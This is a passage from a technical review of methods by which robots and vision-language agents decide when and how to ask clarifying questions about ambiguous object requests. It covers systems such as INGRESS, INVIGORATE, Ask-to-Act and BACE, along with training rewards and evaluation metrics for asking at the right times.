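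*Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) presented INGRESS, a robot arm that asks about one candidate at a time. It generates a description of each object in view, compares these with the user's words, and keeps the objects that match. If several remain, it points at one and asks, for example, "Do you mean this red cup?" It describes the object by its appearance if that description is different enough from those of the other objects, and otherwise by its position. INGRESS has no probabilities to update, so after a "no" it moves on to the next candidate. After a correction such as "no, the cup on the left", it searches the remaining candidates again with the new phrase.

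Shridhar and Hsu compared INGRESS with a robot that pointed at objects and asked "Do you mean this object?" The robots found the right object in all 160 trials, but INGRESS needed an average of 1.16 questions and the other robot needed 1.91. Participants deliberately chose an object other than the one the robot asked about first, and one correction was usually enough for INGRESS. Part of its advantage came from the experiment's rules, which let people correct INGRESS freely but only answer "yes" or "no" to the other robot.

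The wording of the questions probably influenced the answers as well, since about 79% of the corrections mirrored it. For example, when the robot asked about "this apple on the bottom right", a participant would reply "no, the apple on the top left". A few participants said they wouldn't have described the position this way without the robot's example. A robot can therefore encourage descriptions it understands by using similar ones in its questions.

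INGRESS assumed that every object was clearly visible. *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to piles of objects that hide or block each other. The robot gives each object a probability of being the target and updates it with Bayes' rule after every new image and answer. It asks questions like "Do you mean the cup on top?" and plans with a POMDP, which FETCH-POMDP also uses. The robot loses 2 points for asking a question and 10 for picking the wrong object. Under the simple cost rule, these penalties would give a threshold of 0.80 for acting without asking.

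Zhang and colleagues tested INVIGORATE on 100 requests in 10 cluttered scenes. It retrieved the right object in 83% of cases, compared with 68% for a system that never asked questions and acted directly on its neural networks' outputs. Without questions, INVIGORATE's success rate fell by about 17 percentage points. It asked an average of 0.65 questions per request, and more when it had no record of earlier images or answers.

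The benefit of planning several questions ahead was less clear. Zhang and colleagues replaced the planner with a simple rule under which the agent asked whenever several actions looked about equally good. Over 200 requests, the agent asked slightly more questions and made fewer mistakes with the planner than with the rule, but the difference in total reward wasn't statistically significant.

Later systems varied the type of question. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) has the robot ask about attributes such as color, and reports that the robot identified the target in 91% of real-world tests. *Towards Open-World Interactive Disambiguation for Robotic Grasping* (2023) introduced SeeAsk, which uses large pretrained vision-language models so that it isn't limited to a fixed list of objects or words. The paper's abstract reports that SeeAsk outperformed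 earlier systems by a clear margin.

Two of the methods that Liu and Yang compared, confirming one candidate and offering a choice, are adapted from SeeAsk. The two methods did equally well, so that small test gives no reason to prefer either.

Most of these systems fit their descriptions into templates such as "Do you mean …?" Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *InViG* that templates work less well in realistic situations. They collected open-ended dialogues about more than 520,000 images, and their baseline models found the target 45.6% of the time.

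### Questions that people find easy to answer

An efficient question isn't much use if the user can't answer it. Someone who wants the mug they used this morning may remember its color but not whether it is ceramic or enamel.

In the method that Terashima and colleagues published in October 2026, a VLM lists the candidates and describes each by color, size, shape, text, material and illustration. The system calculates the information gain of each attribute, treating all candidates as equally likely, and asks about the attribute with the highest gain. If there is a tie, it chooses the attribute that people remember best. It therefore asks about an attribute with even slightly higher gain when a question about another would be easier to answer.

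The ranking of attributes comes from a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ranked the attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Color came first for cups, with an average rank of 1.45, and size came last, at 4.51. For books and drinks, the text on the object came first.

The researchers then compared three ways of choosing a question for photographs of similar objects, all using Gemini 3.0 Pro. Participants answered the questions and ranked them by ease, with 1 as the easiest.

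| How the robot chose its question | Right object found | Average rank for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with ties broken by memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| The VLM wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The VLM chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |

People found the VLM's single-attribute questions easier than its unrestricted ones, but the answers identified the target less often. An easy question is still a poor choice if its answer doesn't distinguish between the candidate objects.

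The experiment doesn't show how much the memorability ranking contributed, because Terashima and colleagues didn't test information gain alone. The questions also differed in wording. For a shelf of books, their method produced "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", while the VLM that chose its own attribute produced "Which color book would you like?" Naming the options may have helped people give answers that the robot could match to an object.

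The test also covered only the first question, in scenes where one well-chosen attribute was enough. In the kitchen, the robot would sensibly start by asking about color. But if the user answered "white" and the two white mugs were identical, the robot would have nothing left to ask, because location isn't one of the method's six attributes.

Some users may find a picture easier to check than a description. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture to confirm what the user wants. It is unrelated to the 2023 method of the same name, which measures how much a model's answers vary. Given a photograph of a messy desk and the instruction "tidy the desk up", a chatbot asks where things should go, such as whether to put the books on the shelf or leave them on the table. The system then generates an image of the tidy desk, and the user can ask for changes.

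Six people tried it on three scenes. They rated how well the final image matched their intention at 2.90 out of 5, compared with 1.40 for Gemini 2.0, which asked no questions. When Gemini generated the image from the chatbot's clarified instructions, the rating was 2.97, so the improvement seems to come from the questions and not from a better image generator. Both 2.90 and 2.97 are just below the middle of the scale. The study is very small and, dating from early 2025, compares old models.

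The framework deals with how to arrange objects, but the same idea applies to working out which object the user meant. If the user is in another room and can't see the robot point, the robot could send a photograph of the four mugs and let the user tap one.

### Can models find the target by asking?

*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, August 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how well VLMs identify objects through conversation. It uses the same kind of matching game that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used with students. A "director" knows the targets, and a "matcher" has to find them among 12 to 18 pictures. The benchmark has one set of dog pictures, two of baskets and one of tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces. The model being tested plays the matcher, and GPT-5.4 plays the director, using descriptions that people gave in earlier games.

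The benchmark has four versions. In the simplest, the matcher gets a full description and can't ask anything. In the second, it gets the same description and may ask questions. In the third, it gets only the least informative detail from the description and has to ask for the rest. In the hardest, it gets no description and can only ask questions, which the director answers with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The table shows the percentage of targets found by five of the eight models.

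| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One vague detail | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did at least as well when they got one vague detail and could ask questions as when they got a full description and could not. So they could get the missing information when the director was able to describe the target. All eight models did worst when they had to rely on yes-or-no questions, even though they asked the most questions in that version. In principle, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one of 18 pictures, and the matcher had up to 10 turns.

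It isn't clear whether the models chose poor questions or misunderstood the answers. Asking more questions wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more yes-or-no questions than GPT-5.5 but found fewer targets. More reasoning helped when the models could ask questions. On the tangrams, GPT-5.4's accuracy with more reasoning rose from 52.4% to 61.3% when it could ask, but fell slightly, from 50.6% to 48.8%, when it couldn't.

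Even in its best version for each set of pictures, GPT-5.5 was 25.3 percentage points less accurate than people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.8 points less accurate. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the models' weakness, because the people could talk freely and Wang and Rambow, who needed good descriptions, kept only games in which the people did well. The models were also overconfident, most of all when they started with little or no information, so their confidence would be a poor guide to when to stop asking.

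For a robot, these results favor questions that let the user describe the object. If the robot asks "Which mug?", the user might say "the white one with the chip in the handle", a detail that could take many yes-or-no questions to find out.

### What to do with the answer

Users often say more than the question requires. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, the robot that confirmed one candidate at a time asked about a box of medicine by describing its appearance. The user replied with the medicine's name, but the robot ignored it and repeated the question. INVIGORATE makes better use of such replies. If the user says "no, the left one", it rules out the object it asked about, adds "the left one" to the original request, and reassesses the other objects against the expanded request.

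Answers can also be wrong. INVIGORATE assumes that people answer truthfully, so a "yes" reduces the probability of every other object to almost zero. If the speech recognizer misrecognizes the answer, the robot will be almost certain of the wrong object and will fetch it.

An answer is less informative if it might be wrong. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. The robot asks whether the user means the white mug on the counter, and the user says "yes". The probability of that mug rises from 0.40 to 0.86, just above the threshold of 0.83, so the robot can still fetch it. If 15% of answers are wrong, the probability rises only to 0.79, and another question may be worthwhile. An error rate of 10% cuts the question's information gain nearly in half, from 0.97 bits to 0.51. A robot that often mishears its user may do better to point or show a picture than to ask another spoken question.

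The user may also want an object that the robot hasn't detected. INVIGORATE can infer that none of the objects it has found is the target, and then removes them to look underneath. The system without questions or probabilities failed in nearly all such cases because it took the best match among the visible objects. INVIGORATE made a similar mistake once, when the user asked for the "remote" and meant a partly hidden black one. The robot gave that object a very low score and took a white remote without asking.

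As a simple precaution, the robot can reserve some probability for objects it hasn't seen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user wants a fifth mug, which is still in the dishwasher, and the four visible mugs share the other 90% in the usual proportions. If the user says "no" to both white mugs and the red one, the blue mug has a 47% chance of being the right one and the unseen mug has a 53% chance. The robot should then ask where the mug might be, or look around. A robot that assumed it had seen every mug would fetch the blue one. For the same reason, a list of options should end with "or a different one?"

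If the user answers "the green one" but the robot sees no green mug, the robot should say so and ask whether to keep looking.

### When to stop asking

The rule for deciding whether to ask the first question also applies to later ones. After each answer, the robot updates its probabilities and asks again only if the benefit of the next question, or a series of questions, is likely to outweigh the burden of asking.

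If the user confirms that the mug is on the counter, the white mug there is the intended one with probability 0.67. Fetching it immediately would waste 20 seconds on average, so another 10-second question is worthwhile. If the user then says "white", the robot is certain and should stop asking. If only the two white mugs remain and the user says "either is fine", the robot should also stop asking, even though it still has almost 1 bit of uncertainty about which mug was meant, because resolving it wouldn't make the user any more satisfied.

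INVIGORATE also limits how many questions it plans, because Zhang and colleagues assume that people get annoyed after more than three. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Wang and Rambow's benchmark makes the model choose an object when it runs out of turns, which is reasonable in a game. But a robot that still can't tell two medicine bottles apart after several questions shouldn't pick the more likely one just because it has reached a limit. It can bring both and let the user read the labels, or say it doesn't know which one to bring.

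## How can an agent be trained to ask when it should?

A prompt can make a planner ask far more often, as on RoboAbstention, and fine-tuning can make a model better at labelling instructions as ambiguous, as on Ambi3D. Neither result shows that a robot can weigh the burden of asking against the risk of a mistake. Researchers have tried to teach this with examples of good behavior, with preferences between responses, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn higher numerical rewards.

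### Setting the price of a question

Suppose a robot in training earns 1 point for choosing the right mug, loses 1 for choosing a wrong one and loses $\lambda$ for each question it asks. Assume that the user's answer always identifies the mug. If the robot's best guess is right with probability $p$, acting at once earns $2p-1$ points on average and asking first earns $1-\lambda$. The table shows the better choice for four requests at three values of $\lambda$.

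| Request | Best guess right | Acting earns | Price 0.05 | Price 0.33 | Price 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug" | 40% | −0.20 | ask | ask | act |
| "The white mug" | 57% | 0.14 | ask | ask | act |
| "The mug", from a user holding a teapot next to one | 95% | 0.90 | ask | act | act |
| "The red mug" | 100% | 1.00 | act | act | act |

The middle penalty matches the earlier kitchen example, where a question took a sixth of the time that a mistake wasted. At 0.05 the robot asks too often, interrupting the user about the teapot. At 1.30 it asks too rarely, because even a guess that is usually wrong has a lower expected penalty than a question. If questions carried no penalty, training would give the robot no reason to avoid asking about the red mug.

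The training requests matter as much as the penalty for asking. If every request were the ambiguous "the mug", a robot that always asks would earn 0.67 points each time, the most it could get, so training could not favor a robot that asks only when it needs to. If half the requests were for "the red mug", always asking would still earn 0.67, while asking only about the ambiguous requests would earn an average of 0.83. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to questions about images, includes unambiguous cases in its dataset for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Without such cases, a model can end up always asking, as the one trained on InViG did.

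Even with the right penalty for asking and the right requests, a robot may learn not to ask, because early in training it doesn't know how to use an answer. If it asks about "the mug", ignores the reply and fetches the most likely mug anyway, it scores −0.53 points instead of the −0.20 it would get without asking. Training can therefore discourage questions before the robot learns to use the answers. Designers can avoid this by starting with examples of good dialogues or by rewarding useful questions directly.

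### Ask-to-Act rewards the question itself

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) rewarded useful questions directly. In their task, Ask-to-Act, an agent starts at a random place in a simulated home and receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The home contains several cups, and the agent has to find them with its own camera. The candidates can differ in appearance, location or size, or in any two of these. The task has 63 training scenes, 20 test scenes and 42 kinds of object, such as red cups and green bowls.

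The agent is a VLM with half a billion parameters. At each step it chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up an apple, or it writes a question. It can ask whether the target is a particular kind of object, whether it is on a particular piece of furniture, or whether it is the large or small one. A program that knows the target simulates the user and answers "yes" or "no".

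The reward also uses information that the agent doesn't have. Before training, the language model Llama 3 receives a text description of the whole scene and the target. It lists the subgoals for the task and all the efficient sequences of questions. If $K$ is the smallest number of questions that identifies the target, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 10\,[\text{task done}] + 2.5\,[\text{subgoal reached}] + \tfrac{1}{K}\,[\text{useful question}] - 0.05\,[\text{question over budget}] - 0.01$$

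Each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose four cups stand on one table and the user has said that the target isn't the red one. "Is it the blue cup?" then earns a bonus, but "Is it on the table?" does not, because the answer wouldn't rule out any of the cups. The bonus stops after $K$ useful questions, so the agent can't keep earning it by asking more.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also had to correct a bias against questions. A language model tends to give longer texts lower probabilities, so a question starts out less likely than a short command like "pick red bowl". They divided the logarithm of each text's probability by its number of tokens, which made training more stable.

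The table shows success rates in percent and the ratio of questions asked to questions needed. "New tasks" also take place in new scenes, and they require more questions than the training tasks. For example, the agent may have to distinguish three or four objects after practicing with two.

| Agent | Success, new scenes | Success, new tasks | Question ratio, new scenes / new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
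| GPT-4o, full text description and examples | 96.2 | 94.7 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has seen, and examples | 61.8 | 49.2 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2 | 19.8 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| Small VLM, supervised examples | 48.2 | 34.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Small VLM, full reward | 89.8 | 65.2 | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| Small VLM, subgoal rewards only | 34.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Small VLM, success reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
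| Small VLM, full reward but no questions allowed | 33.7 | 22.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Random candidate, perfect planner | 37.3 | 23.7 | – |

With the full reward, the small VLM did much better than the same model trained on about 40,000 examples, and better than GPT-4o whenever GPT-4o had to explore. GPT-4o did best when it received an error-free description of the whole home, so a large part of the difficulty is finding and recognizing the objects.

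The agent trained with subgoal rewards earned points for going to the right cup and picking it up, but none for its questions. It asked nearly four times as many questions as it needed, yet did no better than a planner that chose a candidate at random. It had apparently learned to ask without learning to use the answers. *SAIN* (2026) notes that end-to-end training often makes it hard to inspect how an answer changes what an agent does next. Its navigation system avoids this problem by storing answers explicitly. For example, an answer that helps settle which object is meant becomes a label on the candidates.

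Even the best agent asked about two and a half questions for every one it needed, probably because the penalty for extra questions was so small. The reward deducts 0.05 points for an extra question, plus 0.01 for the step. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so delaying the 10 points for success loses another 0.1. Since an extra question loses about 0.16 points in total and a wrong choice loses at least 10, the agent does better to keep asking until it is about 98% sure. A larger penalty should make it ask less.

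Ramrakhya and colleagues varied the number of questions the agent could ask without a penalty, from $K$ to $K+4$. Agents with larger question budgets succeeded more often but asked more questions. A manufacturer could use this to offer one robot that asks less and another that succeeds more often, though in this experiment each budget required a separate training run.

The paper also reports a score that combines success with efficient questioning, but it is hard to trust. If every task requires a question, the formula gives an agent that asks nothing at most half a point for each success. The agent that couldn't ask succeeded 33.7% of the time in new scenes, so it should score at most 16.9%, but the paper gives 25.7%.

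Ask-to-Act leaves out much of what makes asking hard in a real home. Ramrakhya and colleagues could prepare all the answers and rewards in advance because the questions took only three forms, and they expect a language model's rewards to be less accurate for open-ended questions. The agent's skills also always succeed, so it never drops a cup. The most important omission is that every task takes one to four rounds of questions, so the agent never learns to recognize when no question is needed. The reward formula could handle clear instructions, for which $K$ would be zero and every question would be over budget, but the training data would have to include such instructions.

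### Ask-to-Clarify learns to talk before it learns to move

Ask-to-Act relies on ready-made skills, whereas *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a system both to ask questions and to control a real robot arm directly. A VLM with 2 billion parameters conducts the dialogue. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, produces the arm's movements. A module connecting the two takes the instruction and the image features from the VLM's output and adjusts the features to suit the instruction. For "put the apple on the plate", this should make the features that matter for reaching the apple stand out.

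In the first of two training stages, the VLM learned only to talk. Lin and colleagues photographed objects that differed in some ways but not others, such as two blocks of different colors. For each picture, a large language model wrote an ambiguous instruction, a series of questions and answers, and the clear instruction that resulted. The VLM also learned to end its output with one of four markers, which indicate that the instruction is ambiguous, that the dialogue has clarified it, that the arm should act, or that the robot should refuse because the object isn't there. A simple program reads the marker and either waits for the user, passes the clarified instruction back to the VLM, or starts the arm.

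In the second stage, Lin and colleagues froze the VLM and trained the connection module and the diffusion model on demonstrations with clear instructions. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested each task 20 times. Ask-to-Clarify received ambiguous instructions and had to ask, while the VLA $\pi_0$ received clear ones.

| Tasks | Ask-to-Clarify, ambiguous instruction | $\pi_0$, clear instruction |
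|---|---|---|
| Put one of three fruits on a plate (3 tasks) | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Pour water from one of three cups (3 tasks) | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Stack two blocks in the right order (2 tasks) | 90.0% | 57.5% |

Two other VLAs, $\pi_0$-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, failed every trial even with clear instructions. Inside OpenVLA-OFT, the signals that guide the arm were more than 98% similar for the apple, the orange and the peach.

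Since $\pi_0$ didn't need to ask anything, its lower scores reflect how well it moved the arm. Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller test that gives better evidence about the dialogue, in which they paired $\pi_0$ with a separate 72-billion-parameter VLM that handled the conversation. When the target was on the table, this pair succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and Ask-to-Clarify in 27. When the target was missing, both correctly refused in all 30. So an existing VLA can get a similar benefit from a separate model that asks the questions, although Ask-to-Clarify needs a much smaller model.

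Freezing the VLM was essential. When Lin and colleagues continued to train its language model during the second stage, the robot failed every trial. They conclude that learning to move interfered with the ability to resolve ambiguity. But the robot also failed every trial with clear instructions, so it lost more than the ability to ask. The VLM may have forgotten the markers, since the arm doesn't move without the one for acting. The robot also failed every trial when the VLM was frozen but the connection module was left out.

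The tests don't show whether the robot looks at the scene before it decides to ask. The ambiguous instructions were always "put the fruit on the plate", "pour the water from the cup onto the plate" or "stack the blocks together", and the clear ones named a fruit or a color. The VLM could have learned which sentences call for a question, as the model fine-tuned on AbstainEQA did. A better test would be to say "put the fruit on the plate" with only one piece of fruit on the table.

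### Examples, preferences or rewards?

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of training methods, using a text game built from shopping dialogues. A customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a shop full of jackets. A language model with 7 billion parameters gets a list of the objects the customer could mean, and can ask about up to three attributes, such as brand, price or position, before it names one object. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, so it should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. Two-thirds of the training episodes need no question.

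Before training, the model asked a question in 52% of the clear episodes and didn't ask one in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to help with something else or to put an item in the cart. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model on examples, and used three reinforcement learning methods, each starting from that trained model. The table gives the average reward and how often the model asked exactly as many questions as an ideal player, for the 184 test episodes that needed two questions and the 48 that needed three or more.

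| Method | Learns from | Reward | Right number, two needed | Right number, three or more | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | The ideal action at each step | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% | 3.3 |
| GRPO | Total reward per episode | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% | 3.4–3.5 |
| ArCHer | Reward, with a value for each action | 0.918 | 64.7% | 34.2% | 5.2 |
| BACE | Reward, with a list of remaining candidates | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% | 18–19 |

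The supervised model copied an ideal player that knows the target and always asks about the attribute that best narrows the list. This takes a lot of labelled data. In episodes that needed several questions, the model was right 33% of the time after training on 150 episodes and 71% after about 11,000. Adding 18,600 synthetic episodes raised this to 88%. Copying also treats every deviation from the ideal player as equally bad, whether it is an unnecessary question or a wrong answer. If the penalty for asking a question changes, the model needs new examples.

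Reinforcement learning can train an agent from outcomes alone, but it needs a way to assign credit to individual actions. GRPO plays each episode four times and compares the total rewards. It gives every action in an episode the same credit, so a redundant question gets credit for a useful one asked earlier. In one of five runs, the model largely stopped asking second questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also uses GRPO, but with a separate reward for each turn. ArCHer uses a second network to estimate the value of each question or answer, but the model it trained still tended to stop one question too early.

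Khebour and Krishnaswamy's BACE separates deciding whether to ask from writing the question. The supervised model stays frozen and writes one possible question and one possible answer. A smaller trained component then estimates how many points each would earn and picks the better one. *CLUE* similarly separates the two tasks for images, using an ambiguity detector to determine whether the fine-tuned VLM should ask a question or locate the object.

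After training, more than 99% of BACE's decisions followed a rule that a programmer could have written in one line: ask as long as more than one candidate remains. The rule suits this game, where guessing between two equally likely objects earns nothing on average and asking a question that settles the matter earns 0.9 points. In the kitchen, it would make the robot interrupt the user with the teapot because three other mugs technically remain possible.

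The number of objects listed in the game also shows when to ask the first question, because clear episodes list only one. The model learned this almost perfectly from just 150 examples. A robot has to detect the four mugs before it can count them, and many models fail at detection.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ramrakhya and colleagues, whose agent did far better when trained with reinforcement learning than with examples. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Examples can cover most situations in the text game, but an agent in a simulated home can reach places that no example covers. Ramrakhya and colleagues included only successful examples, so their supervised agent saw few ways to recover from a mistake. Their reward also specified which questions were useful, while the agent trained with GRPO had to learn this from the final score.

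*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) used preference training to teach a household assistant to ask what its users prefer. The assistant is a "student" model that learns from a "teacher" model with access to preferences the student can't see. The student learns to follow the teacher's actions or, when it couldn't have predicted them, to ask a question that would have helped. With users who weren't in the training data, it satisfied preferences 6.1% better than a model that only received a prompt.

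*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes how to build the pairs of responses that this training needs, though for text questions. The student's original response becomes the rejected one, and either the right answer or a helpful question becomes the preferred one. A question qualifies only if it makes the right answer more likely by at least a set margin, so raising the margin removes questions that help only a little.

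Preference training can also change how a model handles clear cases. In *It Depends* (2025), researchers trained a language model on 1,338 preferred responses to improve how it resolved ambiguous references. On clear references, the trained model gave about as many correct responses as before, but it no longer consistently limited them to the things that fitted the description. A designer who tests the model only on ambiguous requests would miss this change.

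### New homes, new words

A robot trained to ask has to work in homes it has never seen. In *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters for the search task that Taioli and colleagues introduced. They built a dataset of about 28,000 examples, about 16,000 of them for training. Each example has a description of the target, an image of a candidate, written reasoning and a verdict of "match", "no match" or "unsure". Those marked "unsure" also include a question. The model first learned to reason and give verdicts, then learned to ask.

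In one test, the VLM saw a series of similar objects, with the target last, and could ask questions before deciding whether each was the right one. Training raised its share of correct decisions from 7.5% to 45.1%. The earlier agent that checks its own descriptions scored 30.3%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.3% without special training, but took 13 seconds per episode instead of about one.

The trained model did worst on the requests that most needed a question. It made 68% of decisions correctly when the description was detailed, such as a blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand, but only 6% when the description was just "bed". The earlier agent made 42% correctly with that one-word description. The trained model tended to decide immediately instead of asking, even though its second stage of training had ten examples with a question for every one without. Training on many example questions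 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ask when a request is as vague as "Bring me the mug".

In the full navigation task, the trained model found 12.2% of targets that were familiar kinds of object, compared with 10.5% for the earlier agent. For new kinds of object, the figures were 9.6% and 7.8%. The improvement carried over to new kinds, but both agents still failed about nine times in ten.

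The other systems have passed narrower tests of transfer. Ask-to-Act was tested on new arrangements of furniture and objects from the same collection as its training scenes. Its success fell from 89.8% to 65.2% when tasks also needed more questions. Ask-to-Clarify was tested at only one table. With half the lights off, its success at stacking blocks fell from 90% to 80%, while $\pi_0$'s fell from 57.5% to 22.5%. With a pomegranate next to a similar-looking apple, Ask-to-Clarify's success at moving the apple fell from 95% to 80%.

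New users also phrase their requests in new ways. According to *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), most instructions in robot training data are short commands that name an action, an object and a destination. People may instead describe the result they want or make an indirect request, and a VLA's success can change substantially with the wording, even when the physical task is the same. A robot that has learned to ask which fruit is meant after "put the fruit on the plate" may not recognize that "I'd like some fruit with that" leaves the same choice open. Training on varied wording would help only if the same sentence appeared in both clear and ambiguous scenes, so that the robot still had to look at the scene to decide whether to ask.

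Adding the decision to ask to an existing VLA may be easier than retraining the whole model. *PICA* (2026) adds a similar decision to $\pi_{0.5}$, but the robot asks a larger model, Astra, instead of the user. A small trained component reads the frozen VLA's internal features, the movement it is about to make and its recent progress, then decides whether to continue or call for help. Astra has no way to tell which mug the user wants, but the same design could call the user instead. It would need different training, because an arm reaching for the wrong mug may move smoothly, without the signs in its movements that reveal a failing grasp.

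## How do you test whether an agent asks at the right times?

A test needs both clear and ambiguous instructions, because an agent can go wrong by asking when it should act or by acting when it should ask. Ding and colleagues note that benchmarks for robots that ask questions usually measure whether the task succeeded, not whether the decision to ask was right. A robot that asks about everything can score very well on such a benchmark.

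The basic measures come from a two-by-two table of whether each instruction was ambiguous and whether the robot asked for clarification. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 instructions, of which 100 are ambiguous. It asks for clarification on 90% of the ambiguous ones and 20% of the clear ones.

| Instruction | Asked | Acted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clear | 180 | 720 | 900 |
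| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The asking rate $a$ is the share of ambiguous instructions that lead to a question, here 90%. The needless-question rate $n$ is the share of clear instructions that do, here 20%. The robot asks 270 questions, 180 of them needless. A benchmark made up only of ambiguous instructions, like RoboAbstention, would measure the 90% asking rate but none of the 180 needless questions.

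The needless questions outnumber the useful ones because most instructions are clear. If $\pi$ is the share of instructions that are ambiguous, the share of questions that the robot needed to ask is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)n}$$

This is 33% in the example. On a benchmark with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous items, the same robot would score 82%. It would score 68% if 32.4% of instructions were ambiguous, which is the share of questions that called for abstention in the survey by Wu and colleagues. A benchmark should therefore publish $a$ and $n$ separately, so that a designer can apply them to the mix of instructions in a particular home.

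The difference $a - n$ is a quick check on whether an agent can tell the two kinds of instruction apart. It is zero for an agent that always asks, never asks or asks at random. On Ambi3D, LLaVA-Video recognized 90% of cases with several objects of one class, while AmbiVer recognized 54%. But $a - n$ was 11 percentage points for LLaVA-Video and 21 for AmbiVer.

### What each question achieves

Rates of asking don't show whether the questions were worth the user's time. Dividing the number of successes by the number of questions doesn't show it either, because a robot that asks a single question in 1,000 tasks would get an excellent ratio. A better measure of success per question is the number of extra right objects that the robot brings because it can ask, divided by all the questions it asks. This requires a second run with questions switched off. The total cost adds up the time lost to questions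 and to wrong objects:

$$\text{total cost} = c \times \text{questions} + L \times \text{wrong objects}$$

The table compares five robots on the 1,000 instructions. As before, a question takes 10 seconds and a wrong mug wastes 60. The comparison assumes that every ambiguous instruction is like "the mug" in the kitchen, where the best guess is wrong 60% of the time. It also assumes that the robots make no mistakes on clear instructions and that one question always identifies the target.

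| Robot | Asking rate | Needless-question rate | Questions | Right objects | Extra right objects per question | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0 | 940 | – | 3,600 |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| Example robot | 90% | 20% | 270 | 994 | 0.20 | 3,060 |
| Selective robot | 70% | 2% | 88 | 982 | 0.48 | 1,960 |
| Ideal robot | 100% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1,000 |

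A test with only ambiguous instructions would rank the robot that always asks equal to the ideal one, with the selective robot well behind both. By total time lost, the selective robot comes second and the one that always asks comes last. Questions save time overall when they each lead to more than $c/L$ extra correct objects on average, which is 0.17 here. The selective robot's questions are just above that threshold, so it does only slightly better than a robot that never asks.

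### Pairs that differ in one respect

An agent can score well by learning how ambiguous instructions are worded and ignoring the room, as the model fine-tuned on AbstainEQA did. Matched pairs of test cases prevent this because the two cases differ only in whether the available evidence is enough to tell which object is meant.

In one scene, the user says "bring me the mug" and four different mugs are in view. In the paired scene, the request is the same but bowls replace three of the mugs, so the robot can't use the wording or the number of objects to decide whether to ask. The robot passes the pair only if it asks in the first scene and acts without asking in the second. A robot that always or never asks would pass no pairs, and one that asks at random would pass at most a quarter of them. The example robot would pass between 70% and 80%, depending on how often its two kinds of mistake fall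 on the same pairs.

Published pairs often change the words instead. For the 184 AbstainEQA questions that require navigation, annotators wrote an ambiguous version about the same target object, so the route starts and ends in the same places. This makes it fair to compare the routes, but the wording can still be a clue that a question is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every question in the benchmark five ways, for a total of 16,360. That reduces the influence of any single phrase, but the vague questions remain vague when paraphrased.

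Wang and Rambow also keep the target fixed and vary only the description. All the models asked questions when they had just one vague detail, which suggests that the detail did leave the target open. Questions about the full descriptions are harder to classify because, as Wang and Rambow point out, a description that worked for one person may leave a model, or even another person, unsure. It would therefore be unfair to count all of these questions as needless.

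A robot could pass the pair of scenes with mugs and bowls just by counting mugs. Two more versions of the scene would expose this. In one, there are four different mugs, but the user is standing beside one of them, holding a teapot. In the other, the four mugs are identical and clean. The robot should act without asking in both, but one that only counts mugs would ask.

### Who decides that an instruction is ambiguous?

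All these measures depend on labels, and people don't always agree on them. The 12 people who labelled Ambi3D had all passed a qualification test, but Ding and colleagues still dropped any instruction on which its three annotators disagreed. For the type of ambiguity, they accepted two votes out of three.

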